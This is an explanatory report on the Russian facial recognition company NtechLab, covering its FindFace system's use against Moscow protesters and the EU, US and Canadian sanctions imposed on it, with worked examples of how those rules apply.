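# Western sanctions against NtechLab, the Russian facial recognition company

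## NtechLab and the use of facial recognition against protesters in Moscow

NtechLab is a Moscow company that makes facial recognition software, which turns an image of a face into a set of numbers and compares it with stored faces to find a match. The company was founded in 2015 and sells its software under the name FindFace. Moscow's city government runs FindFace, alongside rival products, on a network of street, courtyard and metro cameras, and the police act on the results. The European Union froze NtechLab's assets in July 2023 and the United States restricted exports to it in December 2024, both citing the use of this technology against peaceful protesters.

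FindFace started as a phone app for the public. In 2016 a user could photograph a stranger and search for the face among the 200 million profiles on VKontakte, Russia's equivalent of Facebook. After brief but intense publicity, NtechLab withdrew the app and announced that it would redirect the technology towards security and retail customers, according to The Moscow Times (2019). The algorithm was strong. Lena Masri noted in *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of US tech*, a Reuters investigation of March 2023, that NtechLab had won $40,000 in prizes in 2017 and 2019 from IARPA, a research arm of the US intelligence community.

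Moscow tested facial recognition in 2017 and 2018 using FindFace, according to The Bell's *Moscow is expanding its use of face recognition technology*. The first test took place on 12 June 2017, at a protest led by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. An anonymous blogger later published photographs and personal data of participants. A larger test followed at the 2018 football World Cup. According to OVD-Info's *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), Sergey Chemezov, head of the state defence group Rostec, later said that about 500 cameras linked to FindFace Security had led to some 180 detentions in several cities. Live recognition across the city began in January 2020. Biometric Update's *Moscow launches live facial biometrics surveillance network NtechLab CEO calls world's largest* reported that Alexander Minin, then NtechLab's chief executive, called it the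 largest project of its kind in the world.

Published counts of Moscow's facial recognition cameras differ. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), said that every city camera had the technology, about 175,000 in September 2020 and more than 220,000 in 2022. The Moscow Times (2023) reported over half a million such cameras in Russia, 40% of them in Moscow, or more than 200,000, which is close to the Court's count. The European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), in *Surveillance of the population*, cites a 2024 figure of around 230,000 cameras in Moscow "with one third connected" to facial recognition, though it is unclear whether the third refers to Moscow or to the whole country.

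### From camera to police stop

Cameras in Moscow's facial recognition system send their video to the city's Unified Data Storage and Processing Centre (ECHD, from its Russian initials), which is run by the city's Department of Information Technologies. The Department says it keeps footage from residential entrances and courtyards for five days, and footage from places where crowds gather for thirty.

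Software then finds the face in the picture and reduces it to a numerical template. Two photographs of the same person should produce more similar templates than photographs of two different people. The system compares the new template with those of people on a watchlist and returns the probability of a match, usually as a percentage. Ekaterina Abashina, a lawyer with the Russian digital rights project Roskomsvoboda, told OVD-Info that she could find no rule on how high the percentage must be before the police act on it.

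The police supply the photographs. The Moscow City Court has held that the Department receives pictures without names, and that officers with access to the centre use it to look for people who are on the federal wanted list, barred by a court from mass events, or under administrative supervision. When a passer-by matches a photograph, officers get an alert on a phone. Minin said in 2020 that FindFace Security's mobile app delivered these alerts. Cameras in the metro photograph passengers as they go through the ticket gates. People Masri interviewed said officers reached them within seconds or minutes.

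Police also use facial recognition to identify people in recordings of crowds, comparing unknown faces with passport photographs or pictures from social networks. In the case of Dmitry Ivanov, who ran a student protest channel on Telegram, the police report gave a similarity of 77.87% between the face on video and the photograph, although Ivanov was wearing a medical mask.

NtechLab is one of four companies that supply the matching software for Moscow's facial recognition system. In August 2022 the BBC Russian Service examined four maintenance contracts, worth close to 800 million roubles (about $13.4 million), from Elektronnaya Moskva, a company subordinate to the mayor's office. It found four algorithms in use, which were FindFace from NtechLab, FaceSDK from the Moscow company Tevian, Luna Platform from VisionLabs, and Kipod from the Russian-Belarusian firm Synesis. Novaya Gazeta Europe's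 *BBC Russian Service uncovers algorithms used in Moscow's facial recognition system* (2022) quotes the Department as saying that every video stream goes to all four algorithms at the same time and that a formula combines their answers into one result.

### Detentions after protests, and before them

Moscow police began using facial recognition against protesters on a large scale in 2021. That April they let a rally for Navalny pass without the mass arrests of the previous winter, but a few days later they began turning up at participants' homes, workplaces and university classes. OVD-Info, an independent group that monitors political repression in Russia, counted at least 454 such delayed detentions in Moscow and elsewhere that year, 363 of them over the April rally.

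A recording in a case file does not prove that software picked out the face, since an officer may know a prominent activist by sight. OVD-Info infers the use of facial recognition from the number of people the police found who were not public figures, from what officers told them, and from traces in the paperwork such as similarity percentages. Official documents rarely mention the technology. In 2021 OVD-Info found references to facial recognition, or something close to it, in only six first-instance rulings on protest charges, and in four of those the defence had used the phrase. One police report, however, recorded that a "Face Control" system on a ticket gate at Krylatskoye metro station had identified Vladimir Zalishchak, a municipal deputy, as a person under monitoring for breaking the rules on protests.

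For Masri's investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Moscow court cases and concluded that the cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021. Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence*, a graphic summarizing the review, shows that most of the footage came from the Department of Information Technologies and that several case files explicitly mention a facial recognition algorithm. That is few out of more than 2,000 cases, but it fits OVD-Info's view that police prefer to leave the technology out of the file. Defendants appealed 153 of the guilty verdicts, and about 90% of those appeals failed.

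The police also misidentified people. Of 164 people who contacted OVD-Info after the April rally, officers released 33 without a charge sheet, in some cases because they could not match the person in front of them to the person on the screen. They took one man off a train based on four videos, then let him go after he and his lawyer wrote a statement that he had not been at the protest. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2021) also mentions reports of misidentification.

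The Department told Umberto Bacchi (2021), in *Fears raised over facial recognition use at Moscow protests*, that it operated in strict accordance with Russian law, and referred questions about the use of the cameras to law enforcement. The Moscow police did not reply. One case behind Bacchi's questions was that of Mikhail Schulmann, whom police stopped at a metro station in late January 2021. They explained that the "face control" cameras had worked. The lawyer Sarkis Darbinyan later said, in the International Press Institute's *Russia*, that the photograph used for the match came from a 2012 news article about an assault on Schulmann.

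After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, police began stopping people before they had protested. OVD-Info recorded at least 141 such detentions that year. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* lists 37 on Victory Day in May, 43 on Russia's national day in June, 41 on flag day in August, and nine on 22 September, the day after President Vladimir Putin announced a partial mobilisation. Masri interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro. All but one said they understood from the officers that facial recognition had flagged them. Seven said police told them they were being stopped to keep them from protesting. None of the 29 was charged. One of them, a bank employee named Andrey Chernyshov, had stood alone by a fountain with a home-made anti-war poster. A little over a week later, officers stopped him on his way to a protest, released him, and detained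 him again on his way home. The Kremlin passed Reuters' questions to the mayor's office, which did not respond.

The photojournalist Georgy Malets wrote in January 2021 that police had held him at a metro station after registering him as a "political figure" because of a rally he had attended for work. The Christian Science Monitor's *‘The Digital Gulag’* described Yekaterina Maksimova, a journalist and activist who avoided the metro after being detained there five times in a year.

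There is much less public evidence that police used facial recognition against men avoiding mobilisation. The Council of the European Union asserted in *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1495* (2023) that the Moscow police had used the system to track down and detain draftees, but gave no cases or figures. The nine detentions that OVD-Info reported for 22 September 2022 are not evidence of this, because they come from a count of people whom police stopped as likely protesters.

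Later figures are incomplete. After Navalny died in prison in February 2024, police detained at least 19 people whom Moscow's surveillance systems had identified at commemorations, including a woman who had laid flowers, according to an OVD-Info count cited in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024). The EUAA, which spoke to OVD-Info and a human rights lawyer in October 2025, describes Russian surveillance as largely automated by then but gives no newer count of detentions.

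### Glukhin v. Russia

One arrest in the Moscow metro led to a full judgment from an international court. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist then facing up to five years in prison under Russia's protest laws. The police anti-extremism unit found pictures of the ride on a public Telegram channel. The pictures did not name Glukhin, but the unit identified him in less than two days. On 30 August officers arrested him at a metro station and, by his account, told him that the facial recognition cameras had picked him out. A district court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object", the cardboard figure.

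The European Court of Human Rights first had to decide whether the police had used facial recognition, because no document recorded its use and Russian law did not require the police to record it. The police report did not explain how Glukhin had been identified so quickly, and the Russian government offered no explanation other than facial recognition, even though the Court had asked it directly. In defending the arrest, the government also relied on a decree that requires metro cameras able to identify "target persons". The Court read this as an implicit acknowledgement and accepted, "in the particular circumstances of the case", that police had used facial recognition twice, first to identify Glukhin from his image on Telegram and then to find him in the metro.

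Russia argued that Glukhin had committed an offence, that he was not on any wanted list, and that the police had acted lawfully. On 4 July 2023 the Court found that Russia had violated his right to private life and his freedom of expression. It held that live facial recognition is so intrusive that it needs the highest level of justification, and that the police had used it against a man whose peaceful protest had caused no obstruction or danger. The judges declined to rule on whether police may use facial recognition in general. By then the Court had no leverage over Russia, which had stopped communicating with it in March 2022 and left the European Convention on Human Rights that September. The Court kept jurisdiction over earlier events.

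The judges added that they had "strong doubts" about the quality of the Russian law. It lets the authorities process biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", with no limit on the type of offence or the people they may target. In 2024 a group called RKS Global similarly concluded in its report *State of Surveillance* that no federal law explicitly regulates the government's use of facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers spotlight Russia’s opaque facial recognition surveillance system*. RKS Global also criticised the access that police and prosecutors have to data without a judge's oversight. The report is unsigned, and ID Tech's *Secretive group details Russia's biometric surveillance apparatus in new report* described it as well sourced but of unclear provenance. The Record's *Russia upgrades rules for digital spy system SORM* has since described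 the group as a digital rights nonprofit and quoted one of its researchers by name. The anonymity hardly matters for the claim about federal law, which anyone can check.

Russian courts see no such gap. The Moscow City Court has ruled that the Department only compares images and so does not handle personal data, since a police officer adds the name afterwards. OVD-Info calls this untenable because, under Russian law, a photograph becomes biometric personal data once it is used to identify someone, which is the purpose of the comparison.

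Loose rules on access have also led to the sale of surveillance data. In 2020 a Moscow resident, Anna Kuznetsova, ordered a report on her own movements from a darknet seller. She received a month of sightings from 79 city cameras, with addresses. Two police officers pleaded guilty and were fined 10,000 and 20,000 roubles. The Department told Bacchi that reports of illegal access were rare and that it sent them for investigation.

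### American chips

Facial recognition needs fast processors to train algorithms and compare faces. Masri found that at least three of Moscow's four suppliers had used chips from the American firms Nvidia or Intel. The evidence for NtechLab and VisionLabs came from Nvidia's own website, and the evidence for Synesis came from a document about Kipod on Intel's site. Nvidia replied that its brief engagement with NtechLab and VisionLabs had ended before February 2022. Both chipmakers said they had halted shipments to Russia after the invasion and could not always know how customers used their products.

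Nvidia products still reached Russia through third parties. Reuters found at least 129 such shipments in Russian customs records for April to October 2022, at least 57 of them listed as containing graphics processors, the type of chip NtechLab had used. Reuters did not trace any of these shipments to NtechLab or the city of Moscow, and it reported no suggestion that Nvidia or Intel had breached sanctions. The investigation establishes that NtechLab relied on American hardware while that was still legal, but not what hardware the company has used since.

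### Whose algorithm made the match

There is strong evidence that Moscow police used facial recognition against peaceful protesters, but it is much harder to show that NtechLab's software identified any given person. If the Department described its system correctly in 2022, FindFace contributed to every result from the city's cameras, but so did three other products, and an outsider cannot tell whether FindFace alone would have flagged the same face. Case files seldom help settle this. Some police screenshots include the names of the algorithms, and the report on Ivanov mentions one, but OVD-Info's text does not include its name.

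The preventive stops of 2022 are the best-documented abuse, but their link to NtechLab is the weakest. Most of the testimony concerns stops in the metro, and an NtechLab spokesman told Masri that the metro no longer used the firm's technology as of 2022. At least 14 of the 29 people she interviewed had heard officials mention a system called Sfera. Moscow's transport department said in December 2022 that Sfera uses VisionLabs technology, but a VisionLabs executive said he knew of no use of the company's technology in the metro beyond the Face Pay fare system. Masri could not determine what other technology Sfera contains, so NtechLab's statement about the metro remains largely uncorroborated.

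The link is closer for 2021. That year the city named NtechLab as one of three suppliers to the metro, and contracts published in 2022 list FindFace in the citywide system. When asked about the citywide deployment, the NtechLab spokesman cited a non-disclosure agreement and said that the customer manages the software independently. In 2020 Minin had said that the system helps police catch terrorists, paedophiles and pickpockets, and that "the software itself doesn't break any laws or do any harm." Neither man denied that the police had used the system on protesters; their defence was that a supplier is not responsible for what its customer does. The Council of the European Union rejected that defence when it listed NtechLab for "providing technical or material support" for human rights violations, a ground that applies regardless of which company's algorithm identified a particular person.

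## The European Union's asset freeze of July 2023

Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member of the European Parliament's Greens group, raised the idea of sanctioning NtechLab with the Council of the EU, where member states' governments decide on sanctions, two years before the Council acted. In *Human rights sanctions against Russian company NtechLab*, submitted in July 2021, Gregorová (2021) asked whether the company was under any EU sanctions or export controls and, if not, why not. She also asked how four companies in the EU could still cooperate with NtechLab: Futurice in Finland, Kimaldi in Spain, Intrada Capital in Romania and Lurity in Slovakia. She overstated NtechLab's role somewhat by describing it as the operator of Russia's biometric surveillance system. In Moscow, the city's Department of Information Technologies operates the system.

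Gregorová thought the cooperation was hard to reconcile with the EU's new Dual-Use Regulation, which controls exports of items with both civilian and military or security uses. She had led the Parliament's negotiations on the regulation, according to the European Parliament's *Dual use goods*. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI explains that its new "catch-all" clause requires exporters to seek approval once they become aware that a surveillance item is likely to serve human rights violations. The clause might apply to a European firm that sold equipment to NtechLab, but it would not apply to one that bought FindFace or resold it in Europe. Stopping the flow of money to Moscow required an asset freeze.

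On 1 October 2021 the Council's secretariat sent a draft answer to the member states' ambassadors. According to the Council of the EU's *Reply to question for written answer submitted to the Council* (2021), the plan was to adopt it by "silence procedure", under which a text passes unless a government objects. The Council listed NtechLab on 20 July 2023, almost two years after Gregorová's question.

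The demand for evidence may explain part of the delay. In *The EU's Magnitsky Act*, a brief of May 2023, Steven Blockmans argued that high evidentiary standards and the politicisation of human rights sanctions made it very hard for the Council to use its global human rights regime in response to Russian crimes in Ukraine. He was writing about soldiers and their commanders, however, and the Moscow cameras were better documented, in contracts and court files. The judgment in Glukhin's case came out sixteen days before the listing, but the published listing mentions neither that judgment nor any other source.

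### The case against NtechLab

The Council of the European Union added twelve people and five entities to the list of the EU Global Human Rights Sanctions Regime, which was created in December 2020 to sanction serious abuses anywhere in the world. It listed three of the people and all five entities because of Moscow's facial recognition system. Of the other nine people, eight were prison officials whom it held responsible for the treatment of Navalny, and one was a security service officer whom it linked to the near-fatal poisoning of the opposition politician Vladimir Kara-Murza. By December 2023 the regime covered 20 entities, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU Global Human Rights Sanctions Regime*, so the five listed over the Moscow system made up a quarter of the total.

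| Listed party | Role in the Moscow system, according to the Council | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Main Directorate of Internal Affairs (the Moscow police) | Used the system to monitor and detain people | Responsible for the violations |
| Oleg Baranov | Head of the Moscow police | Responsible for the violations |
| Department of Information Technologies | Develops and uses the system and sends its data to the police | Responsible for the violations |
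| Eduard Lysenko | Head of the Department | Responsible for the violations |
| Natalia Sergunina | Deputy mayor in charge of the Department | Responsible for the violations |
| NtechLab | Cooperated with the Department in developing the system | Technical or material support |
| Tevian | Cooperated with the Department in developing the system | Technical or material support |
| Elektronnaya Moskva | Organised tenders for the software | Technical or material support |

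According to the Council, NtechLab "has cooperated" with the Department in developing the Moscow system, and data from the system goes to the police. The Council says the police used the system "as a tool of repression", to monitor and arbitrarily detain journalists and activists who had taken part in peaceful protests, and to track down men evading mobilisation. It concludes that NtechLab therefore provided support for serious human rights violations.

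Most of this is well founded. Contracts document the cooperation, the city has described how the police use the system, and OVD-Info and Reuters documented the detentions. The evidence for the claim about draftees is much weaker, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Under the regime's rules, arbitrary detention counts by itself as a serious violation, while violations of freedom of assembly, the other abuse in NtechLab's entry, count only if they are widespread, systematic or otherwise of serious concern to EU foreign policy.

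The harder question is whether helping to build a system amounts to helping with its abuse. NtechLab's entry does not trace any detention to FindFace or state that the company knew what the police were doing. The regime's rules require neither. They let the Council list anyone who provides "financial, technical, or material support for" violations or is "otherwise involved" in them, with no mention of knowledge or intent. But the police also use the Moscow system to look for people on the federal wanted list, and a supplier could say that it supported only this use. That defence is weak for any work NtechLab did after the spring of 2021, when detentions of protesters were frequent and public, but stronger for the earlier tests of 2017 and 2018. The Council gave no dates for the cooperation, so it is unclear from the entry which period it meant.

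The Council held the Department responsible for the violations themselves, alongside the police, although the Department arrested nobody. In the Council's account, the Department runs the system and hands over the data, whereas NtechLab supported the violations by helping to develop the system. The Council's notion of "support" was broad enough to cover Elektronnaya Moskva, which organised the purchasing. The distinction makes little practical difference, because the same freeze applies to all eight. The three officials are also banned from travelling to the EU.

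The July 2023 list omits Synesis and VisionLabs, two of the four companies whose algorithms the BBC Russian Service had found in the system. Synesis had been under separate EU sanctions over Belarus since December 2020. The Council gave no reason for leaving out VisionLabs, which reportedly had a part in the metro's Sfera system.

### What the freeze forbids, and to whom

The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2020/1998* (2020) sets out the legal consequences of the listing. It freezes all "funds and economic resources" that NtechLab owns, holds or controls. Funds include bank balances, shares and debts owed to the company. Economic resources are other assets, tangible or intangible, that NtechLab could use to obtain money, goods or services. The Regulation also forbids making either available to NtechLab, directly or indirectly. As a Moscow software company, NtechLab may have little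 property in the EU to freeze, in which case this ban matters more than the freeze.

That ban covers economic resources as well as money. These include servers and graphics processors, so a European company may not deliver them to NtechLab, even at full price. The Regulation does not forbid using FindFace itself. A shop that had paid for a permanent licence before July 2023 could apparently keep using it, provided that nothing more of value went to NtechLab.

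The Regulation binds everyone within the EU, EU citizens wherever they are, and companies formed under a member state's law wherever they operate. It also binds any other company for business it does wholly or partly in the EU. It does not bind the city of Moscow or a foreign customer with no EU connection. Each member state sets its own penalties for breaches, and national authorities can authorise exceptions, for instance to let a sanctioned company pay its lawyers.

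NtechLab cannot avoid the freeze simply by selling through a subsidiary. The Regulation covers assets that a listed party controls and payments that reach it indirectly, so money paid to a company NtechLab controls can count as money paid to NtechLab. The Regulation's articles set no ownership threshold for this. A European buyer therefore has to find out who owns or controls an unfamiliar distributor and where the money will end up. Buyers are not liable if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaching the rules. The freeze does not automatically extend to NtechLab's shareholders. The Council can list a company's associates, but it has to name them.

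A German clothing chain that wanted FindFace for its shops, for example, could not pay NtechLab for a licence. Because the chain is German, the ban would apply whether the software was for a shop in Berlin or one in Almaty, and whatever the currency. The ban also covers indirect payments, such as paying a reseller that passes the money on, and deliberately setting up such a route would breach a separate ban on circumvention. If the chain had signed its contract before 20 July 2023 and still owed fees, it could pay them into a frozen account, where the money would have to stay. NtechLab could not obtain compensation in the EU for a payment that the sanctions had blocked.

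Now suppose the chain owns a subsidiary formed under Kazakh law, which buys the licence for shops in Kazakhstan. The Regulation does not bind the subsidiary as long as no part of that business takes place in the EU. But a German citizen who manages the subsidiary may not approve the payment, a bank in the EU may not process it, and the parent company may not finance the purchase or move it to Kazakhstan to avoid the ban. Under EU law, the subsidiary can buy FindFace if it decides and pays on its own, through people and banks the Regulation does not bind. A branch in Kazakhstan could not, because a branch is legally part of the German company.

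### Review and the courts

The Council of the EU must tell a listed company why it was listed and give it an opportunity to respond. The Council must review the decision if the company submits observations or if substantial new evidence appears, and it must review the whole list at least every twelve months. A company can also ask the EU's General Court to annul its listing under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

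Synesis, the supplier of the Kipod software, went to the EU General Court to challenge its original listing and the Council's decisions of 2021 and 2022 to keep it in place. Biometric Update's *Synesis to appeal EU sanctions over misuse of its facial recognition software* reported that the EU had sanctioned the company for the alleged use of its technology to repress protests against President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus in August 2020. Former employees had said that they worked on software for identifying protesters. On 13 September 2023, eight weeks after the Council listed NtechLab, the court dismissed the action and ordered Synesis to pay the Council's costs, according to its official notice of the judgment, *Wyrok Sądu z dnia 13 września 2023 r* (2023). The Belarusian news outlet Pozirk reported that the court had noted that Synesis supplied the authorities with facial recognition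 software used to identify and persecute critics of the regime. A London court had rejected a similar suit against British sanctions that March.

The Synesis ruling is the closest judicial test of the case against NtechLab. It suggests that a vendor cannot expect to win just by pointing out that someone else used its software. It doesn't settle the matter, because the Council had listed Synesis under its Belarus sanctions, which have their own criteria, and the court was judging different evidence. NtechLab could still argue that FindFace was one of four algorithms and that nobody has shown what it contributed.

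A February 2023 ruling on Belaeronavigatsia, the state enterprise that manages Belarusian airspace, seems to weaken the company's other defence, that its customer manages the software independently. Belaeronavigatsia had taken part in diverting a passenger flight to Minsk. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The General Court confirms the restrictive measures adopted against a State-owned enterprise* (2023), the enterprise "could not reasonably have been unaware" that it was contributing to repression. By that test, NtechLab's lack of control over the police would not be a sufficient defence, because the arrests in Moscow were widely reported. However, Belaeronavigatsia was state-owned and more directly involved in the abuse than a software supplier is.

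The age of the evidence may help NtechLab more than either defence. In May 2026 an EU court annulled the February 2025 listing of Mikhail Gutseriev, a Russian businessman sanctioned over his ties to Belarus. Global Sanctions' *EU Court annuls Mikhail Gutseriev’s February 2025 Belarus listing* (2026) reports that the Council had relied on events as old as 2020 and could not presume that his involvement in a potash business had continued. The published grounds against NtechLab date from July 2023, and the best evidence behind them concerns 2021 and 2022. If the Council kept renewing the listing on that basis, the company could make a similar complaint. It might not succeed, because a finding that a company supported past violations does not go out of date as a claim about current business ties does. Winning also did not free Gutseriev from sanctions, because the Council had already relisted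 him in February 2026 on the same basis as before.

### Renewal in December 2026

In December 2023 the Council extended the sanctions regime for three years, to 8 December 2026. Agence Europe's *EU extends sanctions for serious human rights violations by 1 year* (2025) reported that the Council had also extended the listings to the same date. The freeze on NtechLab will end then unless the Council extends it again. The Council made both the 2023 and 2025 decisions on 4 December, four days before the deadline. A lapse would be surprising, given that the number of listed entities grew from 20 to 37 between those two decisions.

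### The surveillance listings of July 2026

For newer cases of Russian surveillance, the Council has used a different framework, which it created in May 2024 for human rights violations and political repression in Russia. The framework runs until 28 May 2027. When the Council last extended it, it covered 72 individuals but only one entity, according to *Human rights violations in Russia*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

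The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1485* (2026), a text prepared for adoption and dated 7 July 2026, adds five companies. One is VK, which owns the social network whose profiles the original FindFace app searched. Another is VK's subsidiary Communication Platform, which develops Max, a state-backed app that phone sellers in Russia must pre-install. The other three, VAS Experts, Norsi-Trans and Citadel, make equipment for SORM, the system through which the Federal Security Service (FSB) intercepts phone calls and internet traffic.

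As with NtechLab, the Council argued that the companies gave technical or material support to repression by the state, but it connected the suppliers to the abuse more carefully. It stated that the SORM makers design their equipment specifically to meet the FSB's surveillance requirements, so they can't easily claim to sell a general-purpose tool. NtechLab can make that claim more easily because it also sells face matching to shops. In VK's entry, the Council went further and accused the company of taking part in the repression by giving the authorities data on users who had criticised the war. That entry also mentions a Russian whom the authorities fined using information gathered through Max, while NtechLab's entry contains no individual case.

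The 2026 text also lists the heads of Communication Platform and of the three SORM makers, so that the freeze would cover their personal assets and the travel ban would apply to them. Two of these heads own their companies. In July 2023 the Council listed the officials who ran the Moscow system, but nobody from NtechLab.

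## United States export controls and the positions of Canada and the United Kingdom

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put NtechLab and Tevian on the Entity List on 11 December 2024, almost seventeen months after the European Union acted against NtechLab. The listing does not freeze assets, but nobody may send either company anything covered by US export rules without a licence. Canada froze NtechLab's assets in February 2026, and its stated reasons concern the war in Ukraine rather than protesters. The United Kingdom does not appear to have listed the company.

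### The Commerce Department's rule

In its rule *Additions to the Entity List* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it listed NtechLab and Tevian, the latter under its legal name, Technology Videoanalysis LLC, because they supply facial recognition software to the Russian government, which uses it "to track and target peaceful protesters and activists". BIS added that their products have become "integral to Russia's mass-surveillance apparatus". Its accompanying press release, *Commerce Adds 8 Entities to the Entity List* (2024), is less precise and could be read to mean that the companies supplied the technology for the purpose of targeting protesters, whereas in the rule BIS accuses only the government of targeting anyone.

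BIS listed six other companies in the same rule, also on human rights grounds. Two were Chinese surveillance suppliers, including the camera maker Uniview, which BIS linked to the surveillance of Uyghurs. The other four, two Burmese and two Russian, had supplied parts to Burma's military.

BIS can list a company without proving its case in court. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. BIS did not publish the facts it relied on for NtechLab. The contracts and detentions that were already public would probably have been enough, since BIS, like the Council, did not have to trace a detention to FindFace or prove what the company knew.

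A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on the list. It adds a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry, so a single department can keep NtechLab listed. The listing has no expiry date, whereas the EU has to keep renewing its asset freeze.

The licence requirement applies to "all items subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, which are the main US rules on exports of commercial and dual-use goods, software and technology. BIS reviews applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning that it expects to refuse unless the applicant gives it a reason not to. Goods already in transit on 11 December 2024 that had not previously needed a licence could still be delivered without one until 10 January 2025.

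### How the American and European reasons differ

BIS and the Council of the European Union both accused NtechLab of supplying technology that the authorities used against peaceful protesters. The Council gave more detail about the victims, describing them as opposition activists and independent journalists who had protested in support of Navalny and against government corruption and the invasion of Ukraine. It also accused the Moscow police of using the system to find draftees. BIS mentioned neither journalists nor draftees. Omitting the allegation about draftees, the least documented of the EU's claims, made BIS's case easier to defend.

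BIS's claims were otherwise broader than the Council's. The Council described NtechLab's work for one city department and how one city's police used the system. BIS referred to the Russian government and said the two companies' products had become integral to a national surveillance apparatus. The best public evidence concerns Moscow, and even there it does not show how much the system depended on FindFace, one of its four algorithms.

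### Why the Entity List is not an asset freeze

The Entity List restricts the supply of controlled software, equipment and technical data to NtechLab, but it does not freeze the company's bank accounts or stop Americans from paying it. An American shop could buy a FindFace licence without breaching the listing, as long as it sent NtechLab none of the controlled items. Other US sanctions, such as those on Russian banks, might still block the payment.

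The United States freezes assets through the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List), which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes and anyone can search by name through OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*. The Treasury does use its powers against technology suppliers, such as First VPN Service, which it sanctioned in July 2026 and which helped ransomware gangs hide their origins. According to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026), such sanctions freeze any assets within US jurisdiction and prohibit transactions with the sanctioned party. If the Treasury did the same to NtechLab, the American shop could no longer buy FindFace.

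NtechLab did not appear to be under a US asset freeze as of 26 April 2026. Base's *Ntechlab*, a profile on a sanctions screening service, reports that a direct search of the SDN List on that date found no match. The profile does show a match on the US government's Consolidated Screening List, but that list combines several others, including the Entity List, so a match there does not mean that the United States has frozen a company's assets.

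### A server from Dubai

Suppose NtechLab orders a server from a distributor in Dubai, and the server contains graphics processors that an American company designed and a Taiwanese factory made. The distributor first has to find out whether US export rules cover the server. The rules cover anything made in the United States, wherever it is now. They also cover a foreign-made server bound for Russia if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, or if its makers used certain American technology or software. Most advanced chips involve American technology and software, so the distributor would probably need a licence.

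Sending the server from Dubai to Moscow would count as a reexport, and the distributor would have to apply to BIS for a license even though it is not an American company. BIS would probably refuse. If the distributor shipped the server anyway, BIS could impose a fine or put the distributor itself on the Entity List, which would cut it off from its American suppliers.

The December 2024 listing changed very little for servers, processors and cameras delivered to Moscow, because the distributor would already have needed a licence for them. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States began requiring licences to send Russia a wide range of technology, including semiconductors, computers, telecommunications equipment and sensors, with a general policy of refusing applications. It also extended its rules to many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. By May 2023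 the licence requirement covered whole customs categories, including machinery and computers, electrical equipment, and optical instruments. These controls applied to every buyer in Russia.

The listing closed some gaps in the Russia-wide controls. It covers the ordinary goods and commercial software that those controls left out, if they are subject to US export rules, and it removes most of the exceptions that would otherwise let sellers supply NtechLab without a licence. US export rules generally do not cover software that its developers have published for anyone to download, so NtechLab can keep using most open-source machine learning tools.

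The listing matters more outside Russia. If NtechLab wanted to buy an American-made server for a project in Dubai and never send it to Russia, controls on exports to Russia would not normally apply. The sale would still need a licence under the Entity List, which applies whenever a listed company is a party to the transaction, even if the goods never leave the country they are in. A server assembled in Asia from Taiwanese-made chips might not need one, because US rules cover fewer foreign-made goods when they are not going to Russia. BIS can extend the rules to more of these goods by adding a footnote to a company's listing, but it did not do so for NtechLab.

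A customer can also buy its own server and license only the software from NtechLab. NtechLab is then not a party to the hardware sale, so its listing does not apply. Moscow's system runs in the city's own data centre, so the main legal barrier to using American processors there is the ban on sending them to Russia. The listing more directly affects the machines NtechLab buys to develop and train its algorithms.

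### Canada's listing

Base's profile gives a misleading count of six sanctions lists that include NtechLab, which it describes as a "broad international consensus". It counts the French and Belgian lists separately from the EU list, although France and Belgium already have to apply the EU freeze. The other three lists are from Monaco, the United States and Canada, but the profile puts Canada's under the heading "Australia".

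NtechLab is item 779 in the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Special Economic Measures (Russia) Regulations* (2026), which took effect on 19 February 2026. The Canadian government announced the sanctions package five days later, on the fourth anniversary of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada expands Russia sanctions on fourth anniversary of the war in Ukraine* (2026).

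The Canadian government gave no specific reason for listing NtechLab. It said more generally that it wanted to weaken Russia's military in the war and reduce its funding, and it described some of the listed organisations as part of a technology sector, including AI, that strengthens Russia's armed forces. It did not mention facial recognition or protesters. Canada probably listed NtechLab as part of Russia's AI industry, because the company appears alongside AI Alliance Russia, the Skolkovo Foundation, the cybersecurity firm Positive Technologies and similar organisations. The listing may be justified on that basis, but Canada published no evidence that NtechLab had helped the military.

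Under the Government of Canada's *Special Economic Measures (Russia) Regulations* (2014), as they stood in February 2025, the government could list anyone it had reasonable grounds to believe had "participated in gross and systematic human rights violations in Russia". Supporting a violation of Ukraine's sovereignty was a separate ground for listing. The government did not say which ground it used for NtechLab, though its explanation fits the second much better.

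Canada had condemned the Moscow system eight months earlier. In the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Special Economic Measures (Russia) Regulations*, dated 13 June 2025, the government wrote that the Moscow authorities had introduced facial recognition to facilitate human rights violations, including arbitrary arrests, and that the systems were reportedly also used to track down draftees. Its wording is close to the EU's, and like the EU, it gave no cases or figures.

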